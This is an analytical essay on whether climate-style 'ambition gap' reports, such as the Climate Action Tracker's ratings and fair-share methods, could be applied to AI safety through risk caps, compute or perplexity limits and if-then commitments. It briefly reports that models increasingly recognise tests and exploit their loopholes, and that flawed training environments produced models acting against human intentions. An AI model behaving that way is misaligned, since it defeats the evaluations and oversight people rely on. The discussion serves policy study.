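- **Climate finance.** They rate developed countries on the money they give to cut emissions elsewhere. The amount given since the Paris Agreement earns up to 200 of the 275 points. The trend, future commitments and an end to public funding of fossil fuels abroad earn up to 25 each. This rating has no warming equivalent.

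Net-zero targets do not count towards the overall rating, because the Tracker considers near-term action decisive. The Tracker also leaves out forests and other land use, where emissions vary greatly from year to year and a fire can release carbon stored in trees.

The analysts calculate the overall rating by first combining the finance rating with the fair share target. They average the result with the rating of the target against the domestic pathway, then average this combined target rating with the policy rating. If a country falls between two categories, it gets the lower one.

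Policies therefore make up half of the overall rating, and the two target ratings make up a quarter each. The analysts compare a developed country's policies with the domestic pathway, so fairness counts for only a quarter of its overall rating. For a developing country whose policies they compare with its fair share, fairness counts for three quarters. A dispute about fairness can thus affect China's overall rating much more than Germany's.

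Germany has pledged to cut its emissions to 65 per cent below their 1990 level by 2030. The Climate Action Tracker rates this target "Almost sufficient" because a 70 per cent cut would be in line with 1.5°C on the domestic pathway. Current policies lead to a cut of 61–63 per cent, one percentage point less than the Tracker estimated a year earlier. Germany is on course to miss its target, but the Tracker still rates its policies "Almost sufficient". It rates the target only "Insufficient" against Germany's fair share. It also rates Germany's climate finance "Insufficient". Germany gives more than most developed countries but would have to give about three times as much to improve its rating.

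The table sets these ratings beside those on the Climate Action Tracker's *China* page.

| | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and action | Almost sufficient (domestic pathway) | Insufficient (fair share) |
| Target against domestic pathway | Almost sufficient | Highly insufficient |
| Target against fair share | Insufficient | Insufficient |
| Climate finance | Insufficient | Not assessed |
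| **Overall** | **Insufficient** | **Highly insufficient** |

We can reproduce the overall ratings by numbering the categories from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Germany scores 3 for both its fair share target and its finance, so the two combined score 3. Averaging this with its 4 for the target against the domestic pathway gives 3.5, and averaging that with its 4 for policies gives 3.75. Ordinary rounding would make Germany "Almost sufficient", but the rule of choosing the poorer category makes it "Insufficient". China scores 2.75, which the same rule lowers to "Highly insufficient".

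The Climate Action Tracker justifies the rule by saying that governments have to act on all fronts. This is reasonable, but it makes the published ratings harsher than the averages behind them. The overall rating also doesn't correspond to a level of warming, because it combines emissions with money. Anyone who combines unlike indicators of AI governance will face the same problem.

In *EU slipping on action amid climate breakdown, aided by Germany* (2026), the Climate Action Tracker kept the EU at "Insufficient" and lowered Brazil from "Insufficient" to "Highly insufficient". Türkiye stayed at "Critically insufficient". Its 2030 target would let emissions grow 35 per cent from their 2023 level, well above what its current policies would produce. The Tracker's *Without rapid climate action, the world is heading to "irrecoverable overshoot"* rates the United States "Critically insufficient"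 and Canada "Highly insufficient".

### The November 2026 projections

The Tracker also adds its country estimates together to project global warming. For most countries that it does not assess individually, it assumes that emissions follow a business-as-usual path. To extend the total to 2100, the analysts keep it at the same relative position within a large set of IPCC scenarios. For example, if emissions are lower than in 60 per cent of the scenarios when the policies or pledges run out, the analysts assume they stay lower than in 60 per cent for the rest of the century. They then use a simple climate model to estimate the resulting warming, as the Climate Action Tracker's *Global emissions and temperature* explains.

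The Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), published in November, gives these results:

| Scenario | Warming in 2100 (°C) | Range (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 2.7 | 2.2–3.4 |
| 2030 and 2035 targets | 2.6 | 2.1–3.2 |
| The same, with binding long-term targets | 2.1 | 1.7–2.6 |
| Optimistic: all announced targets, including net zero | 1.9 | 1.5–2.4 |

The second row leaves out targets weaker than current policies, so the small difference between the first two rows means that keeping every near-term promise would barely change the outlook. Long-term targets, which later governments would have to meet, account for a larger improvement of half a degree.

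The current-policy figure was 2.7°C from 2021 to 2024, fell to 2.6°C in 2025, and has since returned to 2.7°C. The Climate Action Tracker attributes the rise mostly to updated historical data and refined projections rather than to major policy changes. The figure in the third row fell from 2.2°C to 2.1°C. Changes of a tenth of a degree are small beside ranges that span about a degree, and it would be a mistake to read the rise in the current-policy figure as a failure by governments in the past year.

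These figures are close to UNEP's, which are 2.8°C for current policies and 2.6°C for the NDCs, but the two sets are based on different odds. The Climate Action Tracker's *Emissions Pathways* gives an even chance that warming will exceed the Tracker's estimates, compared with a one in three chance for UNEP's. The Tracker's figures would be higher at UNEP's more cautious odds, so where both give 2.6°C, the Tracker's outlook is worse.

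The two assessments share data as well as experts, since UNEP's 2026 report uses the Tracker's 2025 update. Both put the effect of the American withdrawal at up to 0.1°C, but their agreement is only weak confirmation because of this overlap. The Climate Action Tracker calculated the effect as 0.06–0.07°C.

### The dispute over fair shares

A country's fair share depends on which principle of fairness analysts apply, so the choice of principle can decide its rating. In 2017 an assessment using the Climate Equity Reference Calculator, an online tool, found China's pledge nearly in line with 1.5°C, but most other assessments, including some by Chinese institutions, did not. The same tool gives Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates such large emissions allowances that they would be entitled to climate support despite their high incomes. *Effect of discontinuous fair-share emissions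 allocations immediately based on equity* (Robiou du Pont, Dekker and colleagues, 2025) describes both cases.

In *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets* (2025), Dekker, Daioglou and colleagues investigated how much such choices matter. They calculated each country's emissions allowance while varying three kinds of assumptions: physical and social uncertainties, global strategy, and equity. Judgements about fairness had a substantial effect in the short run, but the temperature target and the treatment of gases other than carbon dioxide mattered more in the long run. The Tracker's ratings are for 2030, which is within the period when the choice of fairness principle matters most.

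Dekker and colleagues also estimated that payments between countries for emissions cuts abroad would have to total between 0.5 and 7.4 trillion US dollars in 2030. Despite this wide range, they found that many countries' pledges were insufficient on grounds of fairness.

The Climate Vulnerable Forum, an alliance of countries especially exposed to climate change, publishes the Traffic Light Assessment, which gives a very different impression from the Tracker's list of poor ratings. According to CVF-V20's *Fair Share Pathways to Combat Global Climate Breakdown*, most parties to the Paris Agreement are doing their fair share, but nearly all of the G7 and G20 are not.

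The assessment uses a single equity framework. It gives each country an emissions budget that counts emissions since 1990, and adjusts this for national income and the Human Development Index, a measure of income, health and education. A pledge gets a green light if it fits scenarios that reach 1.5°C, even after an overshoot, a yellow light if it fits scenarios that probably stay below 2°C, and a red light otherwise. In the 2022 edition, the Climate Vulnerable Forum (CVF) found that the G7, with 25 per cent of current emissions, had already used up its entire budget for 1.5°C. The CVF's members, with 5 per cent of emissions and 1.5 billion people, were within theirs.

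Much of the contrast with the Tracker has little to do with fairness. A count of countries gives The Gambia the same weight as the United States, whereas the Tracker concentrates on large emitters. The Traffic Light Assessment also leaves out the least-cost yardstick. In a 2021 example, the Tracker rated Ethiopia's policies and fair share target as compatible with 1.5°C, but rated the country only "Almost sufficient" overall because its conditional pledge fell far short of its domestic pathway.

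CVF-V20 reports that counting emissions from 1950, or changing the measure of capability, makes little difference to the main findings. Robiou du Pont and colleagues also tried an equal allowance per person, which ignores wealth and past emissions, and got similar results for most large emitters. These checks are relevant because readers may suspect that the forum chose a principle that suits its members.

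The Tracker responds to the dispute by using a wide range of equity studies instead of choosing one principle. It weights the studies so that a popular principle doesn't dominate merely because researchers have published more studies of it, and it removes the extremes to limit the influence of any single study. Ritz (2022), in *Towards a Methodology for Specifying States' Mitigation Obligations*, examined the Tracker's approach from a legal point of view and judged its equity tool the best available for this kind of distribution.

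Still, the range is not neutral, because weighting the seven categories equally gives some principles more weight than others. Capability appears in three categories, while equal annual emissions per person has only one. Another category depends on costs, but *National fair shares in reducing greenhouse gas emissions*, an analysis based on international environmental law, excludes cost-based approaches altogether. Robiou du Pont and colleagues also see a problem in combining the studies, because the studies have different starting dates and temperature goals. The resulting range is a numerical compromise and may not match anyone's view of fairness.

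Their main criticism is that most of the studies start a country's fair path at its current emissions and let it fall gradually to the equitable level, so a country can improve its assessment by waiting. Suppose a country emits 100 units, its equitable level is 20, and analysts allow it 20 years to get there in a straight line. If the path starts in 2015, the country may emit 40 units in 2030, so a pledge of 70 is 30 too high. If the country's emissions stay at 100 and analysts restart the path in 2020, it may emit 60 units in 2030, and the same pledge is only 10 too high. If they restart it again in 2025, the country may emit 80, and the pledge is more than fair.

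Robiou du Pont and colleagues, whose listed affiliations include the Tracker's co-producer Climate Analytics, propose starting every path at the equitable level immediately. They tested two formulas. The first, which the Traffic Light Assessment also uses in an adapted form, requires total emissions per person since 1990 to be equal across countries by 2100. The second gives each country a share of the world's remaining emissions proportional to its population divided by its income per person, so a country five times as rich per person as another with the same population would get a fifth of the other's allowance. Richer countries and those with high past emissions also take on more of the carbon removal.

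Under both formulas, the allowances of the United States, Canada and Australia fall below zero before 2035, so these countries could comply only by paying for large cuts abroad. When the researchers added a 20-year transition to the income-based formula, Canada and Australia each dropped nine places in the ranking of G20 countries by the size of their gap, and the United States and South Korea each dropped eight. The transition would shift some of the implied responsibility for climate finance from these four countries to others.

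The new results are stricter than the Tracker's fair shares for the G7, China and South Africa, but more lenient for India. For most of the largest emitters, the choice of method changes the size of the shortfall but not whether there is one. Many rich countries with high past emissions have pledged emissions levels that exceed even an equal per-person share of global emissions under business as usual. India's assessment is less settled because its pledge can be in line with 1.5°C under some of the new formulas, while the Climate Equity Reference Calculator gives it a stricter allowance.

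## The case that a gap needs an agreed goal

Both sides in disputes over fair shares can assume there is a global total of emissions to divide, because a temperature limit and climate physics imply one. AI has no agreed limit and no equivalent physics, and a sceptic can argue that this rules out an AI gap report. On this view, assessors can say how far pledges fall short only if the parties have agreed on an outcome and scientists can work back from it to what the parties must do. Otherwise the required level is just the assessors' opinion about what governments should want. Nobody appears to have published this argument in full, though several authors have made parts of it.

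### From a temperature to a number of tonnes

The calculation works for climate because the warming from carbon dioxide is roughly proportional to the total amount people have emitted. Each additional tonne in the air traps a little less extra heat than the one before, but as emissions accumulate, oceans and forests absorb a smaller share of them, so more of each new tonne stays in the air. These two effects nearly cancel out. In its sixth assessment, the IPCC estimated the warming at about 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a likely range of 0.27–0.63°C.

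Assessors can therefore turn a temperature limit into a carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming reaches the limit. Suppose the limit is 0.6°C away and other gases will cause 0.15°C of that. Carbon dioxide can then cause the remaining 0.45°C, which gives a budget of 1,000 billion tonnes. At 40 billion tonnes a year, roughly today's rate, the world would use it up in 25 years.

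The next step is to turn the budget into a yearly path. If emissions fall in a straight line to zero, they form a triangle on a graph, and the area of the triangle is the total emitted:

½ × 40 × number of years = 1,000

If carbon dioxide emissions must fall in a straight line from 40 billion tonnes a year to zero over 50 years, they have to drop by 0.8 billion tonnes each year, reaching 32 billion after ten years. If countries' pledges would leave emissions at 36 billion tonnes that year, the ambition gap is 4 billion. UNEP's models use the cheapest path instead of a straight line and include other greenhouse gases, but the reasoning is much the same.

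Assessors can add up the pledges because a tonne of carbon dioxide has practically the same effect on global temperature wherever it comes from. If Chile emits a million tonnes less and Poland a million tonnes more, the warming does not change.

An agreed goal also lets assessors publish a required level without recommending a policy. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School, advises that an international assessment should inform policymakers without prescribing solutions, so that it keeps its scientific credibility and stays out of global politics. UNEP can do this because governments chose the temperature limit, and UNEP only calculates what meeting it requires. If assessors had to choose the goal for AI, they would be taking a political position.

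### What AI lacks

AI risks have no common unit. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), groups them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which range from fraud and cyberattacks to loss of control and lost jobs. Climate damage is just as varied, but nobody has to weigh droughts against floods to calculate an emissions gap, because both tend to get worse as the temperature rises. Perhaps no single quantity drives the harms from AI in the same way. Capability is the obvious candidate, but one number describes it poorly. The leading systems that Bengio and colleagues assessed in February 2026 could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture.

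No one knows how much a given effort reduces the risk, either. An assessor would need a figure like the IPCC's 0.45°C, such as how much a stronger filter or a larger safety team reduces the risk. Pouget and colleagues concluded that AI's effects are harder to measure and predict than those of climate change. Nobody systematically collects or publishes information about current systems' capabilities and effects, and companies keep much of it secret for commercial reasons. The technology also changes so fast that important research often comes out before any peer review.

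Even full access to the companies' data would not close what the *International AI Safety Report* calls an "evaluation gap": tests before release do not reliably show how useful or dangerous a model will be in the real world. This is a gap in knowledge, unlike the gaps that UNEP measures. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing had become harder because models more often recognise that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed. Emissions assessors also face measurement error, but measuring a power station's emissions does not reduce them.

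Finally, efforts to make AI safe cannot be added up across countries and companies as tonnes of emissions can. Suppose ten developers each run an independent risk of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The risk is 0.1 per cent for nine of them and 5 per cent for the tenth, so the combined risk is about 5.9 per cent. If the nine eliminated their risk, the total would still be 5 per cent. If the tenth instead cut its risk to 0.1 per cent, the total would be about 1 per cent. An assessor who counted the developers with good safeguards would report 90 per cent, but that figure is almost useless for judging the danger. Adding up the risks themselves would work, at least if they were independent, but nobody can measure them.

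One country's strict rules for its own developers do little to protect it from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, when developers in other countries release them. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026).

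Governments also disagree about what the problem is. Pouget and colleagues pointed out that many low-income countries, as well as China and France, may worry more about missing the economic benefits of AI than about the risks of advanced systems. When an international panel reviewed a draft of the first *International AI Safety Report*, the Irish representative objected that its tone was too negative. At Copenhagen, governments argued about who should cut emissions and by how much, but they at least agreed on the need to avoid too much warming.

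### A maximum probability of catastrophe

One way to answer the sceptic is to propose a goal. The closest equivalent to a temperature limit would be a maximum tolerable probability of catastrophe, because it is about the outcome itself. With such a limit, a report could calculate:

Ambition gap = probability of catastrophe if everyone keeps their promises − tolerated probability

The Singapore Consensus lists practical thresholds for unacceptable risk among the priorities for research on biological and chemical weapons. On the loss of human control over AI, it calls for researchers to define clear red lines that developers can apply in practice. It therefore treats thresholds as worth having but still to be developed.

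Governments would have to specify the period as well as the probability, because a risk of 0.1 per cent a year comes to nearly 5 per cent over 50 years. They would also have to define what counts as a catastrophe, and decide whether to set one limit for the world or one for each developer.

Even if everyone agreed on all this, assessors would still not have a usable estimate of the gap. Engineers can estimate how often an aircraft part fails because they have records of many similar parts. Nobody has such records for AI catastrophes, so an assessor would have to rely on expert judgement. If experts' estimates ranged from 0.01 to 5 per cent a year and the limit were 0.1 per cent, the pledges could be anywhere from more than sufficient to 4.9 percentage points short. UNEP's first estimate in 2010 also ranged from no gap to a very large one, but its analysts could measure emissions every year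 and compare the results with their projections. Assessors could not check their estimates of AI risk this way, because no AI catastrophe has ever happened.

### A cap on computing power

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is much easier to measure. Developers know how much they use, and the unit is the same everywhere. If governments agreed on a cap for a single training run, a report could state how far the largest planned run would exceed it.

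The difficulty is that the same amount of compute produces more capability every year. The research organisation Epoch AI explains that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, had required developers to report to the government above that level. If it had been a global cap, a gap report would have found those models comfortably within it.

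A cap on compute would therefore have to fall as software improved, and an assessor would need to know how fast. Compute still matters, and Anthropic's chief science officer thinks it may be the most important resource in AI development. But a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2035 will cause about as much warming as one emitted today, whereas a computing operation in 2035 will probably contribute to a much more capable model than one performed today.

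Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed instead limiting the share of its compute that a company spends on making AI more capable. Companies would publish how they divide their compute, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In one of their illustrations, a company spends 64 per cent on capabilities research. Against the 15 per cent cap they analyse, the gap would be 49 percentage points.

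Such a gap would be easy to publish for one company but hard to add up across several. A company with a million chips could spend 15 per cent of them on capabilities research and still use more than twice as many as a company with 100,000 chips that spent 64 per cent. Larsen and Dean also did not derive the cap from a tolerable level of risk. They estimate that, from January 2027, it would delay an intelligence explosion, a rapid spiral in which AI systems build ever better AI systems, by a year. They think this is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, so the world would probably still be in danger even if every company closed its gap.

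### A limit on capability, measured by perplexity

The most prominent proposal for a shared limit came from OpenAI. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may surpass human abilities. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports their suggestions that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, and that developers should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. This would be a kind of if-then commitment shared by all the leading developers.

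Their yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. To calculate perplexity, researchers take a text that the model has not seen and record the probability, p, that it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens:

Log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

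Perplexity = e raised to the power of the log-perplexity

If a model gave the three tokens of a very short text probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛, its log-perplexity would be 1.39 and its perplexity 4. On average, the model would be as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss", and lower is better.

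Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki argues that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict a very large body of text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the main passage. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68–0.7, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2 if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual. Developers would commit not to cross a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

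Unlike a probability of catastrophe, this would give a gap report numbers to subtract. Because lower scores mean more capable models, the calculation runs in reverse:

Ambition gap = agreed limit − lowest log-perplexity that developers plan to reach

If the limit were a log-perplexity of 0.70 and a developer planned a model at 0.66, the gap would be 0.04. An assessor could also express it as time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the scores that OpenAI published for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A gap of 0.04 is therefore about three months of progress at the recent rate, or almost two years at the earlier one. The change in speed may be less certain than it looks. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that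 it may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of text for the test.

Constantin pointed out that OpenAI's leaders did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen if one broke it. If the limit loosened over time, the gap could also shrink because the benchmark had moved, which was the problem UNEP had in 2026.

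### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the exchange of data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

His main objection is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for doing them well. The table compares the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of capability. The figures come from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

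| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different scores. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates the least it can probably do, but not the most. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing that the company's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which supports Kaplan's conclusion. On that reading, a gap report based on perplexity would have recorded almost no change over a period of rapid progress.

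The second drawback is that developers could easily get round the limit by changing their training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never uses the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to tokens that do occur. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones could be hard to tell from legitimate changes in method.

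Kaplan's third concern is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this training, and ifeng.com (凤凰网) reported that the company has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, developers could close the perplexity gap while increasing the risk. With carbon dioxide, by contrast, lower total emissions reliably mean less warming.

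Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall (95 per cent confidence interval 35–75 per cent). If closed models behaved the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, so a report could show a gap of zero while models kept improving.

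Some objections to perplexity are easier to answer. Davidmanheim noted that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity. If the negative logarithms of the token probabilities in a sentence add up to 12, the log-perplexity is 1.2 over 10 tokens but 0.8 over 15, although the prediction is equally good. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this was not hard. Developers also test their models on different texts, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared test set.

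Perplexity also penalises confident mistakes so heavily that it can favour the less accurate model. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyses this problem mathematically. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 60 per cent nine times out of ten and 0.1 per cent once. Another gives it 60 per cent seven times and 30 per cent three times, and in those three cases gives a wrong token a higher probability. The first model's best guess is right more often, but its perplexity is 3.2, worse than the second's 2.1. The problem matters more when two models are close in strength, or close to a limit, than when they are far apart.

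The hardest problem is that nobody knows what a given score means for safety. Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear at 0.68–0.7. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Assessors can give perplexity a common unit and use it to compare developers, but they cannot derive a required score from a tolerable level of risk. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still think a limit would do some good, because they want AI development to slow down now, which does not require knowing the exact danger point. That is a reasonable argument for having a limit, but it does not give assessors a way to calculate how low the limit should be.

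Kaplan would track loss and three other measures: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would also place outside auditors in the companies to check the figures. The extra measures would give a fuller picture, but a gap report would then have to set required levels for three or four measures instead of one.

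### How much the climate goal settles

The main reply to the sceptic is that the climate goal does not fix the required level either. In 2026 UNEP's gap to 1.5°C fell from 25 to 16 GtCO2e because analysts replaced the benchmark, although the treaty had not changed. The invented budget of 1,000 billion tonnes shows that this can happen even when the physics is certain. Emissions could stay at 40 billion tonnes for ten years, using up 400 billion, and then fall in a straight line to zero over the next 30 years, using up the other 600. The limit and the budget would be the same, but the required level after ten years would be 40 billion tonnes instead of 32. Pledges of 36 billion would then be more than enough, instead of leaving a gap of 4 billion.

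This shows that assessors must make judgements even when the goal is agreed. But anyone can calculate that, after the delay in the example, emissions must fall by 1.3 billion tonnes a year instead of 0.8 once they start to fall. UNEP could likewise print its old and new gaps side by side, with the extra warming that the new benchmark allows. If a company postpones a safeguard by a year, nobody can calculate how much more it must do later to make up for the delay. Someone assessing the gap for AI would also have to make more choices, and others would find them much harder to check.

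The sceptic's case contains two conditions, an agreed outcome and a known relation between that outcome and what people do. The second matters more for the calculation. The Copenhagen conference only took note of the 2°C limit, yet UNEP published a gap within a year. UNEP also publishes gaps for both 1.5°C and 2°C, so readers can use the one they prefer. If scientists learned how much each safeguard reduced the risk of catastrophe, assessors could do the same for AI, with gaps for a tolerated risk of 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, before any government had agreed to one of them. Without that knowledge, assessors couldn't calculate a gap even if every government agreed on 1 in 1,000. Agreement would mainly give the result authority, since governments can't easily dismiss a goal they have chosen themselves.

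There is therefore a strong case against a single figure for how far the world is from safe AI. But waiting for the missing science is also risky. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The sceptic's argument is much weaker against a narrower gap. If developers adopted a perplexity limit of 0.70, a plan to reach 0.66 would be 0.04 beyond it, whether or not 0.70 was a safe limit. The gap would measure whether developers were keeping to the limit, and the choice of limit would need a separate justification.

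## The case for measuring AI safeguards against promises and standards

An assessor can measure a gap in AI safeguards without knowing how likely a catastrophe is or how much risk the world should accept. The assessor only needs a rule that states which protections must be in place once a model becomes dangerous in a particular way. Similarly, if a building code requires sprinklers in every building above a certain height, an inspector can count the tall buildings that lack them, even though nobody has agreed on a tolerable number of deaths from fire. Somebody still has to justify the code, but the inspector can start work before that debate is settled.

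AI has the beginnings of such a code, because several leading developers have written rules for themselves. In *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, listed twelve companies with published policies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

### If-then commitments

Many of these policies contain if-then commitments, which are promises to have named safeguards in place if a model reaches a given capability threshold. If the safeguards are not ready in time, the developer delays the model's release, or stops developing it, until they are. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

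Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The threshold, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that this person has a substantial chance, say more than 10 per cent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The imagined attacker has a college education and some time and money but no relevant expertise. Once a model crosses the tripwire, its developer has to meet two conditions:

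- **Safe deployment.** Even a determined user must reliably fail to get such advice from the model.
- **Secure weights.** Terrorists must be highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model. Whoever has them can undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

Karnofsky argues that people can accept such a promise without agreeing on whether the danger is close. Suppose one official expects a model to cross the tripwire next year and another thinks no model ever will. Both can support the promise, because the first expects it to bring strong safeguards soon and the second expects it to cost little more than the price of some tests.

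This answers part of the sceptic's case, since nobody has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe to see whether a developer has kept its promise. If-then commitments also settle the dispute about timing, which is more polarised than the one about adequacy. But the two officials still have to agree that the capability would be dangerous and that the safeguards would be sufficient, and Karnofsky acknowledges there is little mature science on either point.

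Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe a version of the same structure that an assessor could put numbers to. A developer chooses a key risk indicator, which is a measurable stand-in for the danger, and a key control indicator, which is a measurable stand-in for how well the safeguards work. When the first reaches its threshold, the second has to reach its own:

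Safeguards gap = control level required at the risk level reached − control level measured

Suppose a developer promises that if a model can complete at least half of a set of difficult hacking tasks, its filters will stop at least 99 per cent of testers' attempts to misuse it. The model completes 60 per cent of the tasks, and the filters stop 96 per cent of the attempts. The gap is only 3 percentage points, but four attempts in a hundred succeed when the promise allowed at most one. Such gaps are often clearer when stated as failure rates.

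If the model had completed only 40 per cent of the tasks, the promise would not have applied and the gap would have been zero, even with no filters. The result therefore depends as much on the capability test as on the safeguards. The ideal test in Karnofsky's example would be to give novices the model and see whether they could build a weapon, which is out of the question. Researchers can instead set them laboratory tasks of similar difficulty with harmless materials, or have a human expert stand in for the model to find out where advice helps most. The most common tests are much cheaper and consist of questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them is probably not dangerous, but a high score doesn't show whether a model is dangerous.

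A model can also perform poorly in a test but better later, when somebody prompts it differently or gives it more tools. Some developers therefore leave a buffer by applying the safeguards when a model comes near the threshold. An assessor has to check the buffer too, because a careless capability test can hide a large gap.

Karnofsky limits this approach mainly to harms that developers can prevent in advance, and excludes those that build up from many small incidents. A report on the safeguards gap could cover weapons and cyberattacks, and perhaps loss of control, but it would be of little use for assessing job losses.

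### The gap to a developer's own promise

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies of this kind before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They agreed to define thresholds at which the risks from a model would be intolerable without safeguards, to explain how they had chosen those thresholds, and to set out how they would keep risks below them. In the extreme case, they would not develop or release a model at all. Outsiders could check the promise to publish because it named the companies and set a deadline.

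The Midas Project, a watchdog organisation, used its Seoul Commitment Tracker to check whether companies had met their commitments. According to ITU's summary, six companies had met them fully, four had met them in part and six had fallen short. The implementation gap is therefore the ten companies out of sixteen that missed at least one component, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI (The Midas Project, 2025).

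The Midas Project also graded the companies. Six got an F, and none got higher than Anthropic's B-, even those that had met every part of the commitments. It found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete across all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. A company can do everything it promised in Seoul and still have a weak policy, because the signatories promised to have thresholds and procedures but let each company decide how demanding to make them.

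Counting companies also requires a fixed list. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined after the summit. If four signatories without a policy had joined the original sixteen shortly before the deadline, the share in full compliance would have fallen from 38 to 30 per cent, even though none of the sixteen had done worse. An assessor can avoid this by reporting newcomers separately.

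The newest promises are in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, though the White House now lists SpaceX in place of xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls on their models, independent audits and review by a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

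The September text had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| Deadline | Promise by each company |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
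| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet and review compliance |

With six companies and five promises each, an assessor would have 30 entries to check, 18 at the end of December and 12 a month later. Few promises about AI are so easy to audit. In February 2027 somebody could publish a table showing which entries the companies had completed, and the number not completed would be an implementation gap in the strict sense.

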